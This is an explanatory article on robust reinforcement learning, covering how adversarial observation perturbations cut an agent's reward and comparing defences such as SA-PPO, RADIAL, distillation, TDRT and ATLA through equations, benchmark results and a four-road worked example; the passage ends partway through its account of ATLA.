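# Robust Reinforcement Learning: Training Objectives That Limit the Damage of Observation Attacks

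## How a false observation becomes lost reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible from its environment. Engineers have applied it to board games, video games, robot control and driving. Most current agents choose their actions with a deep neural network, and a tiny, well-chosen change to such a network's input can flip its output. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues showed in 2017 that game-playing agents have it too. Stronger attacks followed. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) traces this history and notes that even state-of-the-art robust agents have remained susceptible.

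*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. Observation attacks change what the agent observes without changing the world itself. A common example is a doctored stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a speed limit. Defences against these attacks either make the agent's decisions harder to change or alter the training objective so that the agent prefers courses of action on which a wrong decision loses little reward.

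### States, actions and returns

OpenAI's introductory guide *Part 1* defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment. An observation is what the agent receives, which may omit part of the state. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, a single number that may be negative. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps each observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states, observations, actions and rewards in that run.

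The return is the total reward over a trajectory. Many methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Two functions forecast the return. The value function gives the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-function gives the expected return when the agent first takes some action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field:

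$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

The difference $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$ is the advantage of $a$, which is what the agent gains (or loses, if negative) by taking $a$ once and then returning to its policy. An attack that misleads the agent at a single step causes this kind of one-time departure from the policy.

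### An attacker who changes only the observation

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, a reward function $R$, a discount factor and the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds an attacker $\nu$ and, around every state $s$, a neighbourhood $B(s)$ of states that the attacker may show in place of $s$.

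When the true state is $s$, the attacker picks a false state $\nu(s)$ from the neighbourhood. The agent sees only $\nu(s)$ and takes the action its policy prescribes there, but the reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state $s$. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that reads its position from GPS. When the reading is wrong, the car steers by the false position and drives into a wall, even though neither the wall nor the car's true position has been altered by the error.

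The value of the policy under this attacker satisfies

$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\big]$$

The false state appears in the equation only as the policy's input, while rewards and transitions depend on the true state. A false observation can therefore lower the return only by changing what the agent does, as *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) explicitly notes for the same sort of attacker. If the attacker instead chooses, at every state, the member of $B(s)$ that leads to the lowest value, the equation gives the policy's worst-case value. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly converges to this value for any fixed policy.

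An observation attack can remove all the reward a policy would earn on clean observations. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which the best clean policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. An attacker who shows the second state in place of the first, and the first in place of the second and third, makes the policy choose the wrong action in every state, which reduces its total reward to zero. A policy that acts at random ignores its observations, so no observation attack can change its reward, which is above zero. Nobody would deploy the random policy, but the example shows that ranking policies by clean return is a poor way to predict their ranking under attack.

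Without a limit, an attacker could show the agent anything. The usual limit is an attack budget $\epsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make to any one component of the observation, so that $B(s) = \{\hat s : \lVert s - \hat s\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon\}$. On Atari video games, Zhang and colleagues set $\epsilon = 1/255$ with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, which is one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. On Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated legged robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, they allow changes of 0.075 and 0.05 respectively to normalised sensor readings. These budgets are small by human standards, but they are a modelling convenience, and a real attacker may exceed them.

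The name "robust reinforcement learning" covers several related problems. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities can vary within some set. That model suits a robot whose mass or limb length differs from the simulator's. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes attacks on observations from attacks on dynamics. A partially observable Markov decision process resembles an observation attack more closely because the agent sees only an imperfect signal of the state, but its observation probabilities are fixed in advance, whereas a worst-case attacker chooses the signal based on the agent's policy. Once the attacker's strategy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary partially observable problem.

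### How often the action changes, and what each change costs

An attack succeeds when it changes the action the agent takes, and its damage is the return lost because of that change. An attack can easily succeed without doing damage, as the game of Pong shows. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) perturbed a frame in which the ball was far from the agent's paddle, with no effect on the reward. When they perturbed a frame in which the ball was about to arrive, the agent moved down instead of up and missed the ball. Lin and colleagues measure an attack's success by the reward it takes away, so their measure does not separate success from damage. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) report the share of attempts that changed the selected action separately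 from the score.

A short calculation makes the split exact. Take a policy that always picks one definite action for each observation, and follow a trajectory under attack, with true states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. Then

$$V_\pi(s_0) - \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(V_\pi(s_t) - Q_\pi(s_t, a_t)\big)\Big]$$

This follows from replacing each $Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)$ with the reward at that step plus the discounted clean value of the next state. The clean values cancel between successive steps, leaving only the starting value and the rewards. If the attack fails to change the action, $Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)$ equals $V_\pi(s_t)$ and the term is zero. If it succeeds, the term is how much worse the wrong action is than the right one in the true state. The total loss is therefore a sum with one term per successful attack, and a defence can reduce the number of terms or their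 size.

The amount of reward lost depends on the agent's state when the attack succeeds, and the agent's own earlier choices largely determine that state. Those choices also interact with the attacker's, so one wrong action can lead to a state where the next wrong action loses far more reward. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes perturbations as compounding along trajectories in a way that has no counterpart in supervised learning, where each input is independent of the others.

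Much of the early defensive work treated the agent as a classifier of situations and tried to make the classification stable. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) argue in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* that this lowers the chance of a successful attack but leaves the effect of one as large as before. Citing earlier work, including Belaire's own, they say that agents need to learn "safe trajectories" through purpose-built objectives, rather than only a "robust decision classifier", so that the attacks that do succeed have less effect. The central question is whether changing the objective reduces that effect, and how much clean return is lost.

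The argument needs two premises. The first is that some attacks will succeed whatever the defender does. Belaire and colleagues argue that observation spaces are too large for anyone to ensure that all similar observations lead to similar actions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a deeper reason, using a small grid of cells that contains a goal and some traps. The agent has no neural network. It looks up the best move for each cell in a table, and without an attacker it reaches the goal and earns a reward of 1. An attacker who can only report an adjacent cell in place of the true one still makes the agent run into a trap repeatedly, so its total reward falls without limit. Zhang and colleagues call this an intrinsic weakness of the policy, distinct from the fragility of the network that computes it.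 Smoothing the network doesn't remove this weakness, because neighbouring cells require different moves.

The other premise is that the task lets the agent choose a safer trajectory. If the only way to the goal is along a narrow ledge, an agent that must reach the goal has no such choice, and only its accuracy on the ledge matters.

### Four options and one attack

In a simple example, an agent chooses before any attack whether to take the cliff road, the inland road or the fenced road, or to stay at home. Each road has a fork, where the agent may be in either of two mirror-image states that need opposite turns. The two states are within the attack budget of each other, so an attack can show the agent the mirror image of its true state. If the attack succeeds, the agent takes the wrong turn. Let $p$ be the probability that the attack succeeds. The example ignores discounting.

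| Option | Correct turn pays | Wrong turn pays | Damage of a successful attack | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff road | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 − 110p |
| Inland road | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 − 2p |
| Fenced road | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Stay home | 0 | (no turn) | 0 | 0 |

Without an attacker, the cliff road is best. Clean return gives the agent no reason to avoid it, since an agent that always turns correctly never loses the 100. As $p$ rises, the cliff road becomes worse than the inland road at 1/54 (just under 2%), the fenced road at 3/110, and staying home at 1/11. The inland road is the best of the four options between 1/54 and 1/2, and the fenced road is best above 1/2.

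Comparing attack success rates alone would be misleading. An agent on the cliff road that falls for 5% of attacks expects a reward of 4.5, while one on the inland road that falls for 40% expects 7.2. The attack success rate on the cliff road would have to drop to about 2.5% to match that reward. If a defender can keep the rate below 1/54, the cliff road is the right choice and the safer roads only waste reward. These numbers don't establish which situation a real agent is in.

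### Training without attacked episodes

Agents that are attacked during training tend to do better against the attackers they have met than against others. Belaire and colleagues, in the regret paper, use "adversary-agnostic" for methods that avoid this dependence on particular attackers because the agent never interacts with a perturbed environment while it learns. For example, the inland road's advantage follows from the payoffs at two nearby states, and an agent can compare those payoffs without ever meeting an attacker who exploits the difference.

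Agnostic training still assumes a limit on the attacker's reach, because the agent needs a value of $\epsilon$ to know which states to compare. Belaire and colleagues build their objective around all states within $\epsilon$ of the observed one. If the assumed budget is too small, the agent may miss the mirror state altogether, while a budget that is too large makes it guard against confusions that cannot happen. Belaire and colleagues test this assumption in a limited way by letting their worst-case attacker search a neighbourhood about 20% wider than the one in training.

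Methods outside the agnostic family make the same assumption. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* has its agent act on attacked observations during training and assumes that $\epsilon$, or an upper bound on it, is known. Its threat model excludes changes that alter the meaning of a scene and exceed the budget, such as those made by image-generating diffusion models.

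The term "adversary-agnostic" is slightly imprecise. One method by Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham simulates an attack to estimate which true states could underlie an observation. They still count it as adversary-agnostic because the agent does not train against a specific attacker in the environment.

### The attacks that serve as tests

Seven attacks recur in the experiments on these defences. They differ in how much computation they require and in whether they target the action or the return.

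- Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the observation in several small steps, each along the gradient that most disturbs the network's output, and pulls the result back inside the budget after every step. Against agents with a discrete set of actions, the usual aim is to dislodge the top-ranked one. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, notes that such iterative attacks often outperform single-step ones.

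- Maximal action difference (MAD), from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, searches the neighbourhood for the observation at which the policy's action probabilities differ most from those at the true state. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance-like quantity between probability distributions. The attack needs no estimate of value.

- Robust SARSA, from the same paper, first learns a Q-function for the victim's fixed policy, with a penalty that keeps the estimates steady when the action changes slightly. It then follows the gradient of that function to an observation that elicits a low-value action.

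- SA-RL is the learned attacker from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues. It is itself a reinforcement learning agent, its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and it needs no access to the victim's network. Against one simulated robot, Robust SARSA brought the victim to a halt with a small positive reward. The learned attacker made it run backwards and earn a large negative one.

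- PA-AD splits the attacker's work in two. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, train a "director" to choose the direction in which to push the victim's action probabilities, and an "actor" then computes an observation that pushes them that way. The director handles at most 18 action probabilities in an Atari game, where SA-RL would have to learn to output whole images.

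- The Strategically Timed attack of Lin and colleagues waits until the agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst, and then pushes it towards the worst. On five Atari games it cut the reward as much as an attack on every frame did, with a quarter as many attacks.

- The Critical Point attack comes from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker learns a model of the environment, simulates the possible short sequences of wrong actions, and strikes only if one of them leads somewhere bad enough, for instance far from the centre of the road. A single attacked step was enough in the driving simulator TORCS, and two were enough in Pong.

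MAD, and PGD in its usual form, target the action. Both would treat a changed turn on the fenced road the same as one on the cliff road, so they can change many of an agent's actions without reducing its reward much. The other five use some estimate of how much reward a wrong action loses, though the estimates vary in quality. The Strategically Timed attack estimates this loss from how strongly the agent prefers some actions over others. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham class it as a long-horizon attack, along with PA-AD and Critical Point, and call PGD and MAD myopic. Sun, Zhang and colleagues had objected earlier that its trigger considers only the current step and ignores the states that follow. A myopic attacker keeps the victim from taking its best action at the current step. In an illustration by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, the strongest attacker instead leads the victim step by step into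 a trap.

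## Making the policy harder to fool

Policy smoothing tries to make successful attacks rarer. It adds a training penalty whenever the policy's output at a state differs from its output at a nearby state. If the output hardly changes within the attack budget, an attacker has little to exploit.

Zhang and colleagues chose this approach in their 2020 paper partly because a more obvious one, attacking the agent during training, had failed. When they attacked an agent's observations during half of its training steps on Hopper, the one-legged robot, its return without attacks was 174, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. So they kept the training episodes free of attacks and changed the loss function to make the policy robust.

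### The smoothing penalty

Their method for robot control is SA-PPO, for "state-adversarial" PPO. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a popular training algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The network outputs an average action $\mu(s)$, and the agent draws its actual action from a normal distribution around that average, with a covariance $\Sigma$ that is the same in every state. For two such distributions the Kullback–Leibler divergence is just a scaled squared distance between the averages. The penalty adds up the largest such distance in each neighbourhood:

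$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{PPO}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

The sum runs over states the agent visited in clean episodes. Training minimises the usual PPO loss plus this penalty times a weight, which Zhang and colleagues set to a value between 0.003 and 1 for each task.

A deep Q-network (DQN) works differently. It estimates a Q-value for every action and takes the highest, so a change in its estimates matters only if another action comes out on top. With $a^*(s)$ for the top action at the true state and $c$ for a small positive constant, the SA-DQN penalty is

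$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DQN}} = \sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*(s)}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

The bracket is positive if some observation in the neighbourhood makes another action rank above $a^*(s)$. Training lowers it until $a^*(s)$ leads by at least $c$ throughout the neighbourhood, after which the penalty has no further effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that this closely resembles robust image classification, with $a^*(s)$ as the correct label. Neither penalty depends on how much reward the changed action would lose in the true state.

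### Searching a neighbourhood or bounding it

Computing either penalty requires finding the worst observation in a neighbourhood, which contains too many observations to check one by one. Gradient search starts near $s$ and moves towards observations that change the output more. In SA-PPO the search can't start at $s$, because the distance there is zero and so is its gradient. Zhang and colleagues also add random noise to every step. SA-DQN uses projected gradient descent. Either search may miss the worst observation, so the agent can train against a penalty that is too small.

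Convex relaxation computes an upper bound on the maximum. Suppose an input $x$ may lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron computes $10x-5$ and replaces negative results with zero. Then $10x-5$ lies between −1 and 1, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a guaranteed range for every output of the network. This simplest version, interval bound propagation, is fast, but its bounds are loose. It would put $x-x$ between −0.2 and 0.2 because it doesn't track that both terms come from the same input. Tighter versions enclose each neuron's response between straight lines and keep track of such dependencies. In every version, the true maximum cannot exceed the upper bound, so training to reduce the bound lowers the limit on how large the maximum can be.

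In the Atari tests, both versions of SA-DQN scored a perfect 21 in Pong under attack, but only convex relaxation could guarantee that no attack within the budget would change any action during the test games. In Road Runner, convex relaxation scored 44,732 under attack, against 20,402 for gradient search. Gradient search did better on the simulated robots, scoring 6,074 under attack on Humanoid against 4,690 for convex relaxation, possibly because a loose bound restricts the policy more than necessary.

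The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for the convex version. The attack is ten-step PGD on the four games and the most damaging of five attacks on the three robots.

| Task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| Road Runner | 45,534 | 0 | 44,638 | 44,732 |
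| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

These were large gains for 2020, and smoothing also raised Humanoid's return without an attack. The two smaller robots still lost more than half their return under attack. Zhang and colleagues caution that a guarantee about actions rarely yields a guarantee about reward, because the dynamics of most tasks are too complex.

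### How much a small divergence guarantees

The case for smoothing rests on a theorem in the same paper. The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ between two sets of action probabilities is 0 when they agree completely and 1 when they have no action in common. Under the worst attacker $\nu^*$,

$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big\}\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

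$$\alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max_{s,a,s'}|R(s,a,s')|$$

The proof treats the agent under attack as a second policy that receives clean observations but draws its actions from $\pi(\cdot|\nu^*(s))$. It then applies a 2017 result by Achiam and colleagues, which limits how far the returns of two policies can differ when their action probabilities are close. SA-PPO penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it is easier to compute than the total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ and gives an upper bound on it.

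In the constant, the 1 accounts for reward lost at the step where the action changes, and the fraction accounts for reward lost afterwards. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards matter over roughly 100 steps. The agent can err at each of those steps, and each error can reduce the reward over the next 100, so the fraction comes to 9,900 and $\alpha$ to 19,802 times the largest reward. But no policy can lose more than 200 times the largest reward, which is the difference between receiving that reward at every step and receiving its negative at every step. The bound is therefore informative only if the divergence stays below about 0.01 at every state. A deterministic policy has a divergence of either 0 or 1 at each state, so the bound is useless if an attack can change the action at even one state.

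The bound is this loose because it assumes the worst separately at every stage. It treats every state, including those the agent never visits, as if it were as sensitive as the most sensitive one. It also assumes that the agent never recovers from an error, whereas a walking robot that stumbles may regain its balance within a few steps.

The formula for lost return in the previous section gives a more revealing bound. Let $D$ be the largest divergence in any neighbourhood, and $\Delta$ the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values at any one state. A changed observation can then cost at most $D\Delta$ at each step, so

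$$V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\ \le\ \frac{D\,\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Setting $\Delta$ to its largest possible value, $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)$, gives nearly the same constant as the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. They in effect assume that any wrong action may lose as much return as the reward scale permits. Smoothing reduces $D$, and keeping the agent to states where wrong actions lose little return reduces the relevant $\Delta$.

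### RADIAL and the cost of a wrong action

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, bring the cost of a wrong action into the penalty. Their framework, RADIAL, minimises $\kappa\mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}}+(1-\kappa)\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, a mix of the ordinary training loss and an adversarial loss that they compute with interval bounds. For a DQN that took action $a$, the adversarial loss at a state is

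$$\sum_y \underbrace{\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)}_{\text{cost of }y}\cdot\underbrace{\max\big(0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\eta\big)}_{\text{overlap}}$$

Here $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ are the upper and lower bounds over the neighbourhood, and $\eta$ is a safety margin equal to half the value lost by choosing $y$ instead of $a$. The overlap is zero when the lowest possible value of $a$ exceeds the highest possible value of $y$ by at least that margin. If $a$ is worth 10, an overlap with an action worth 9 gets a weight of 1, and an overlap with an action worth 2 gets a weight of 8. Oikarinen and colleagues reason that swapping two equally good actions does no harm, so the network doesn't need to prevent it.

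On the fenced road in the earlier example, this weight would be zero, and on the cliff road it would be 110. RADIAL therefore concentrates on the dangerous fork. It does not change the agent's choice of road, however. The Q-values still come from the ordinary loss, which assumes that the agent will see correctly at every later step, so the cliff road keeps its clean value of 10.

With PPO, RADIAL uses worst-case action probabilities. PPO compares each action it tried with what it expected, then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. RADIAL-PPO replaces the current probability in this calculation with

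$$\hat\pi(a_t|s_t)=\begin{cases}\underline{\pi}(a_t|s_t) & \text{if the advantage is at least zero}\\ \overline{\pi}(a_t|s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If observations in the neighbourhood could move an action's probability anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, the loss uses 0.4 for a good action and 0.9 for a bad one. This loss is never smaller than the PPO loss under attack. Minimising it raises the guaranteed probability of good actions and lowers the highest possible probability of bad ones.

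Oikarinen and colleagues trained their Atari agents for a budget of 1/255 and then attacked them with budgets up to five times as large. At 5/255, RADIAL-DQN still scored 21 in Pong and 23,820 in Road Runner, compared with −19.75 and 3,350 for SA-DQN. Its whole training run took 17 hours, while SA-DQN took 35 on the same hardware. The gains did not extend to every task. On the simulated robot Half Cheetah, an ordinary PPO agent beat both smoothed agents under MAD attacks of up to 0.075. On the training levels of Jumper, a platform game, RADIAL cut the clean score from 8.69 to 6.59.

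The same paper introduces Greedy Worst-Case Reward, a test that needs no attacker. At every step, the test uses bounds on the network's output to find which actions some observation in the neighbourhood might trigger, and the agent takes the one with the lowest Q-value. SA-DQN scored 44,300 on Road Runner under PGD and zero on this test, while RADIAL-DQN scored 45,770. The zero may be too harsh, since the test counts every action the bounds can't rule out, but a good score under PGD is still weak evidence of safety. On Freeway, having more actions guaranteed stable did not bring more reward. SA-DQN had a guarantee for every action and earned 30, while RADIAL-DQN had one for 99.8% of its actions and earned 33.25.

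Both methods protect against small changes to individual pixels or sensor readings, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn readers not to take "robustness" to mean more than that. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) supports this warning by showing that ordinary agents handled changes in brightness, contrast and rotation better than SA-DQN and RADIAL agents did.

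### Smoothing without computing a perturbation

SA-PPO and RADIAL agents act only on clean observations during training, so both methods are adversary-agnostic in the sense used here. Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020) use the term more strictly in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They classify Zhang and colleagues' method as dependent on an adversary because its training requires computing perturbations.

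Their alternative starts from an ordinary, fragile agent, the teacher. A second network, the student, learns to copy the teacher's actions from 100,000 recorded examples, a technique called policy distillation. Let $G(s)$ be the gap between the probability the student gives to the teacher's action and the probability it gives to a rival. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$G(s+\delta)\approx G(s)+\delta\cdot\nabla_s G(s)$$

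The attacker controls $\delta$, but the student can enlarge the clean gap and shrink the gradient. The first part of the loss rewards a high probability for the teacher's action and an even spread over the others. With six actions and a probability of 0.4 on the teacher's choice, putting the remaining 0.6 on one rival gives a gap of −0.2, while spreading it evenly puts 0.12 on each rival and gives a gap of 0.28. The second part penalises the gradient of the first part with respect to the observation. Training does not use the attack budget.

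The student scored 1,617 on Bank Heist without an attacker and 1,606 under a 50-step PGD attack at 3/255. On Road Runner, its clean score was 29,252, about a third lower than SA-DQN's. Qu and colleagues also compare attacked return as a percentage of clean return, which doesn't show how much clean return the student lost. On that measure, their method leads or ties in all five games they tested, including Road Runner.

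A larger concern is that all the attacks in these tests follow gradients with respect to the observation, which the training shrinks. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes perturbations harder to generate, although they argue that a large gap reduces the problem. They did not test an attacker that learns by trial and error, which needs no gradient from the victim. The approximation also ignores the network's curvature, so it gives no guarantee at a fixed perturbation budget. Finally, a perfect student copies the teacher's route, even if that is the cliff road.

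### Smoothing early steps more strongly

The methods so far penalise a sensitive output equally at every step of an episode. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024; ICLR 2026) gives early steps more weight. It considers a different attacker, who wants the victim to carry out a particular behaviour. Such an attacker might steer a self-driving car past a certain shop, which need not lower the car's reward much.

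A defender can't know the attacker's goal in advance, but can limit how much any attacker gains. Let $G_{\text{adv}}$ be the increase in the attacker's reward per step, averaged with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ on step $t$, and let $\bar R$ be the largest size of that reward. Yamabe and colleagues prove that

$$\Big(\frac{G_{\text{adv}}}{\sqrt2\,\bar R}\Big)^2\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi\circ\nu(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

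where the average is over states the agent reaches without an attacker, and $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy under attack. An altered action at step 5 changes which states the agent reaches at step 6 and at every step after that, while an altered action near the end has little time to spread. The bound therefore gives early divergences more weight. Their Time-Discounted Robust Training (TDRT) copies this by multiplying the smoothing penalty at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. In other respects its penalty is that of SA-PPO, and it uses convex relaxation too. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty at step 300 has about 5% of its initial strength, which frees the policy to make fine distinctions late in an episode.

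The tests of TDRT used ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, in opposing pairs such as opening and closing a window. The attacker tried to make an arm trained for one task perform the opposite task, and each defence faced six attacks. When the attacker wanted the window closed, the best attack earned a reward of 4,505 against an undefended agent, 4,270 against an agent trained with a learned attacker, 485 against SA-PPO and 482 against TDRT. The attacker earned less against TDRT than against SA-PPO in five of the ten tasks and more in the other five.

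TDRT's clean return was higher in all ten tasks, by 28.2% on average. Two tasks account for much of that average, and the median gain is about 13%. One of the two, drawer-close, is also where TDRT's defence failed. SA-PPO limited the attacker's reward to 4 there, though its own clean return fell to only 2,156. TDRT nearly doubled the clean return to 4,237, but the attacker collected 4,860, slightly more than from an undefended agent. Discounting would also give almost no protection against a danger that comes late, such as a cliff at step 300.

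### Smoothing on the cliff road

The four-option example shows a limit of smoothing. A policy that acts identically in the cliff road's two mirror-image states must be wrong in one of them. If it turns left or right with equal probability in both, the attacker has no influence, but the agent's expected return is (10 − 100)/2 = −45, which is worse than staying at home.

Partial smoothing falls in between. If the agent takes the wrong turn on a clean observation with probability $q$, its clean return is $10-110q$, and its return when the attacker always swaps the two states is $-100+110q$. On this road, each point that smoothing adds to the attacked return lowers the clean return by one point.

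Smoothing can still change the route indirectly. Once $q$ exceeds 1/54, the agent crashes often enough in clean episodes that the inland road gives a higher return, and ordinary training will move the agent there. SA-PPO's penalty does not directly reward this switch, because it acts on the policy's output at states the agent has already visited. An agent with $q$ at 1% still prefers the cliff road, where its return is 8.9 without an attacker and −98.9 with one who always succeeds.

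Defenders of smoothing can reply that mirror states are rare. Two Atari frames that differ by one brightness level almost always call for the same move, and an agent that treats them differently has a faulty network, which smoothing repairs with little downside. The Pong and Road Runner results fit this picture, though whether neighbouring states generally share a best action is a separate question. Smoothing adds only one term to the loss and doesn't require training an attacker. It also limits damage when the divergence is small everywhere. For example, at a single decision where the choices differ by 110 in return, a divergence of 1% can lower the expected return by at most 1.1.

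Smoothing also has an advantage when the attacker's goal is something other than lowering the victim's reward, because training objectives built from that reward offer little protection against such an attacker. In the window-closing test, an agent trained to minimise regret under attack gave the attacker a reward of 4,261, nearly nine times as much as the smoothed SA-PPO agent did.

However, the guarantee requires a small divergence at every state, and training achieves this for most states but not all. The attacks that still succeed can do a lot of damage. When Belaire and colleagues compared defences, attacks on RADIAL succeeded least often but caused the largest drop in performance.

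## Training against a learned attacker

Training episodes under smoothing contain no attacks, so the agent's rewards never reflect the damage a successful attack would do. Adversarial training, the main alternative, makes the agent act on attacked observations and learn from the resulting rewards. A route where mistakes do serious damage then earns little reward during training, so the agent learns to avoid it through ordinary reward maximisation.

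How well this training works depends heavily on the attacker. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained agents against an older attack that follows the gradient of an estimated value function. On Hopper, such an agent scored 291 under the strongest of six types of attack, while an agent with no defence scored 636. They concluded that the training attacker had been too weak, and looked for the strongest one possible.

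### The attacker's decision process

Suppose the agent's policy $\pi$ never changes. To an attacker, the policy is then just another part of the environment. The attacker sees the true state $s$, and its "action" is the false state $\hat s$ that it shows the agent. The next state and the attacker's expected reward follow from what the agent does in response:

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

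$$\hat R(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')$$

The minus sign makes every reward the agent earns a loss for the attacker. A large penalty keeps the attacker from choosing any $\hat s$ outside the neighbourhood $B(s)$. With this reward and penalty, the attacker's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process in which maximising return is the same as minimising the agent's return. Under mild conditions, such a process has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, so a single attacker achieves the agent's worst-case value in every state.

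Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore search for the best attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a network outputs a change to the observation, and the program clips that change to the budget. The agent acts on the altered observation, and PPO trains the attacker to maximize the negative of the agent's reward. The attacker can let the agent earn reward now if that leads to a larger loss later. On Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, the learned attacker cut an undefended agent's score from 5,687 to −872.

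### ATLA: alternating between agent and attacker

The attacker is optimal only against the policy it trained on. If it stays fixed while the agent trains, the agent can learn to exploit it. On the cliff road from the four-option example, if the attacker always swaps the two mirror-image states, the agent learns to turn the opposite way from what its observation calls for. That agent earns 10 under attack but −100 when there is no attack.

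Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), the method of Zhang and colleagues, repeats two steps. The agent plays a batch of episodes against the current attacker and updates its policy. The attacker then plays a batch against the new policy and updates its own. On the cliff road, the attacker would stop swapping once the agent had learned to reverse its turns. If the mirror states are equally likely, an attacker that made the observation uninformative would limit the agent to −45 there, and the agent would do better on another road.

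Against any given attacker, the agent faces a partially observable problem, so remembering past observations can help. An agent that knows which cell it was just in can rule out some false reports of where it is now. In the small grid where an attacker had repeatedly trapped the agent, Zhang and colleagues used a planning program for partially observable problems to find a policy with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward against that attacker. Such planners do not scale to robots, so ATLA uses an LSTM, a neural network with a learned memory.

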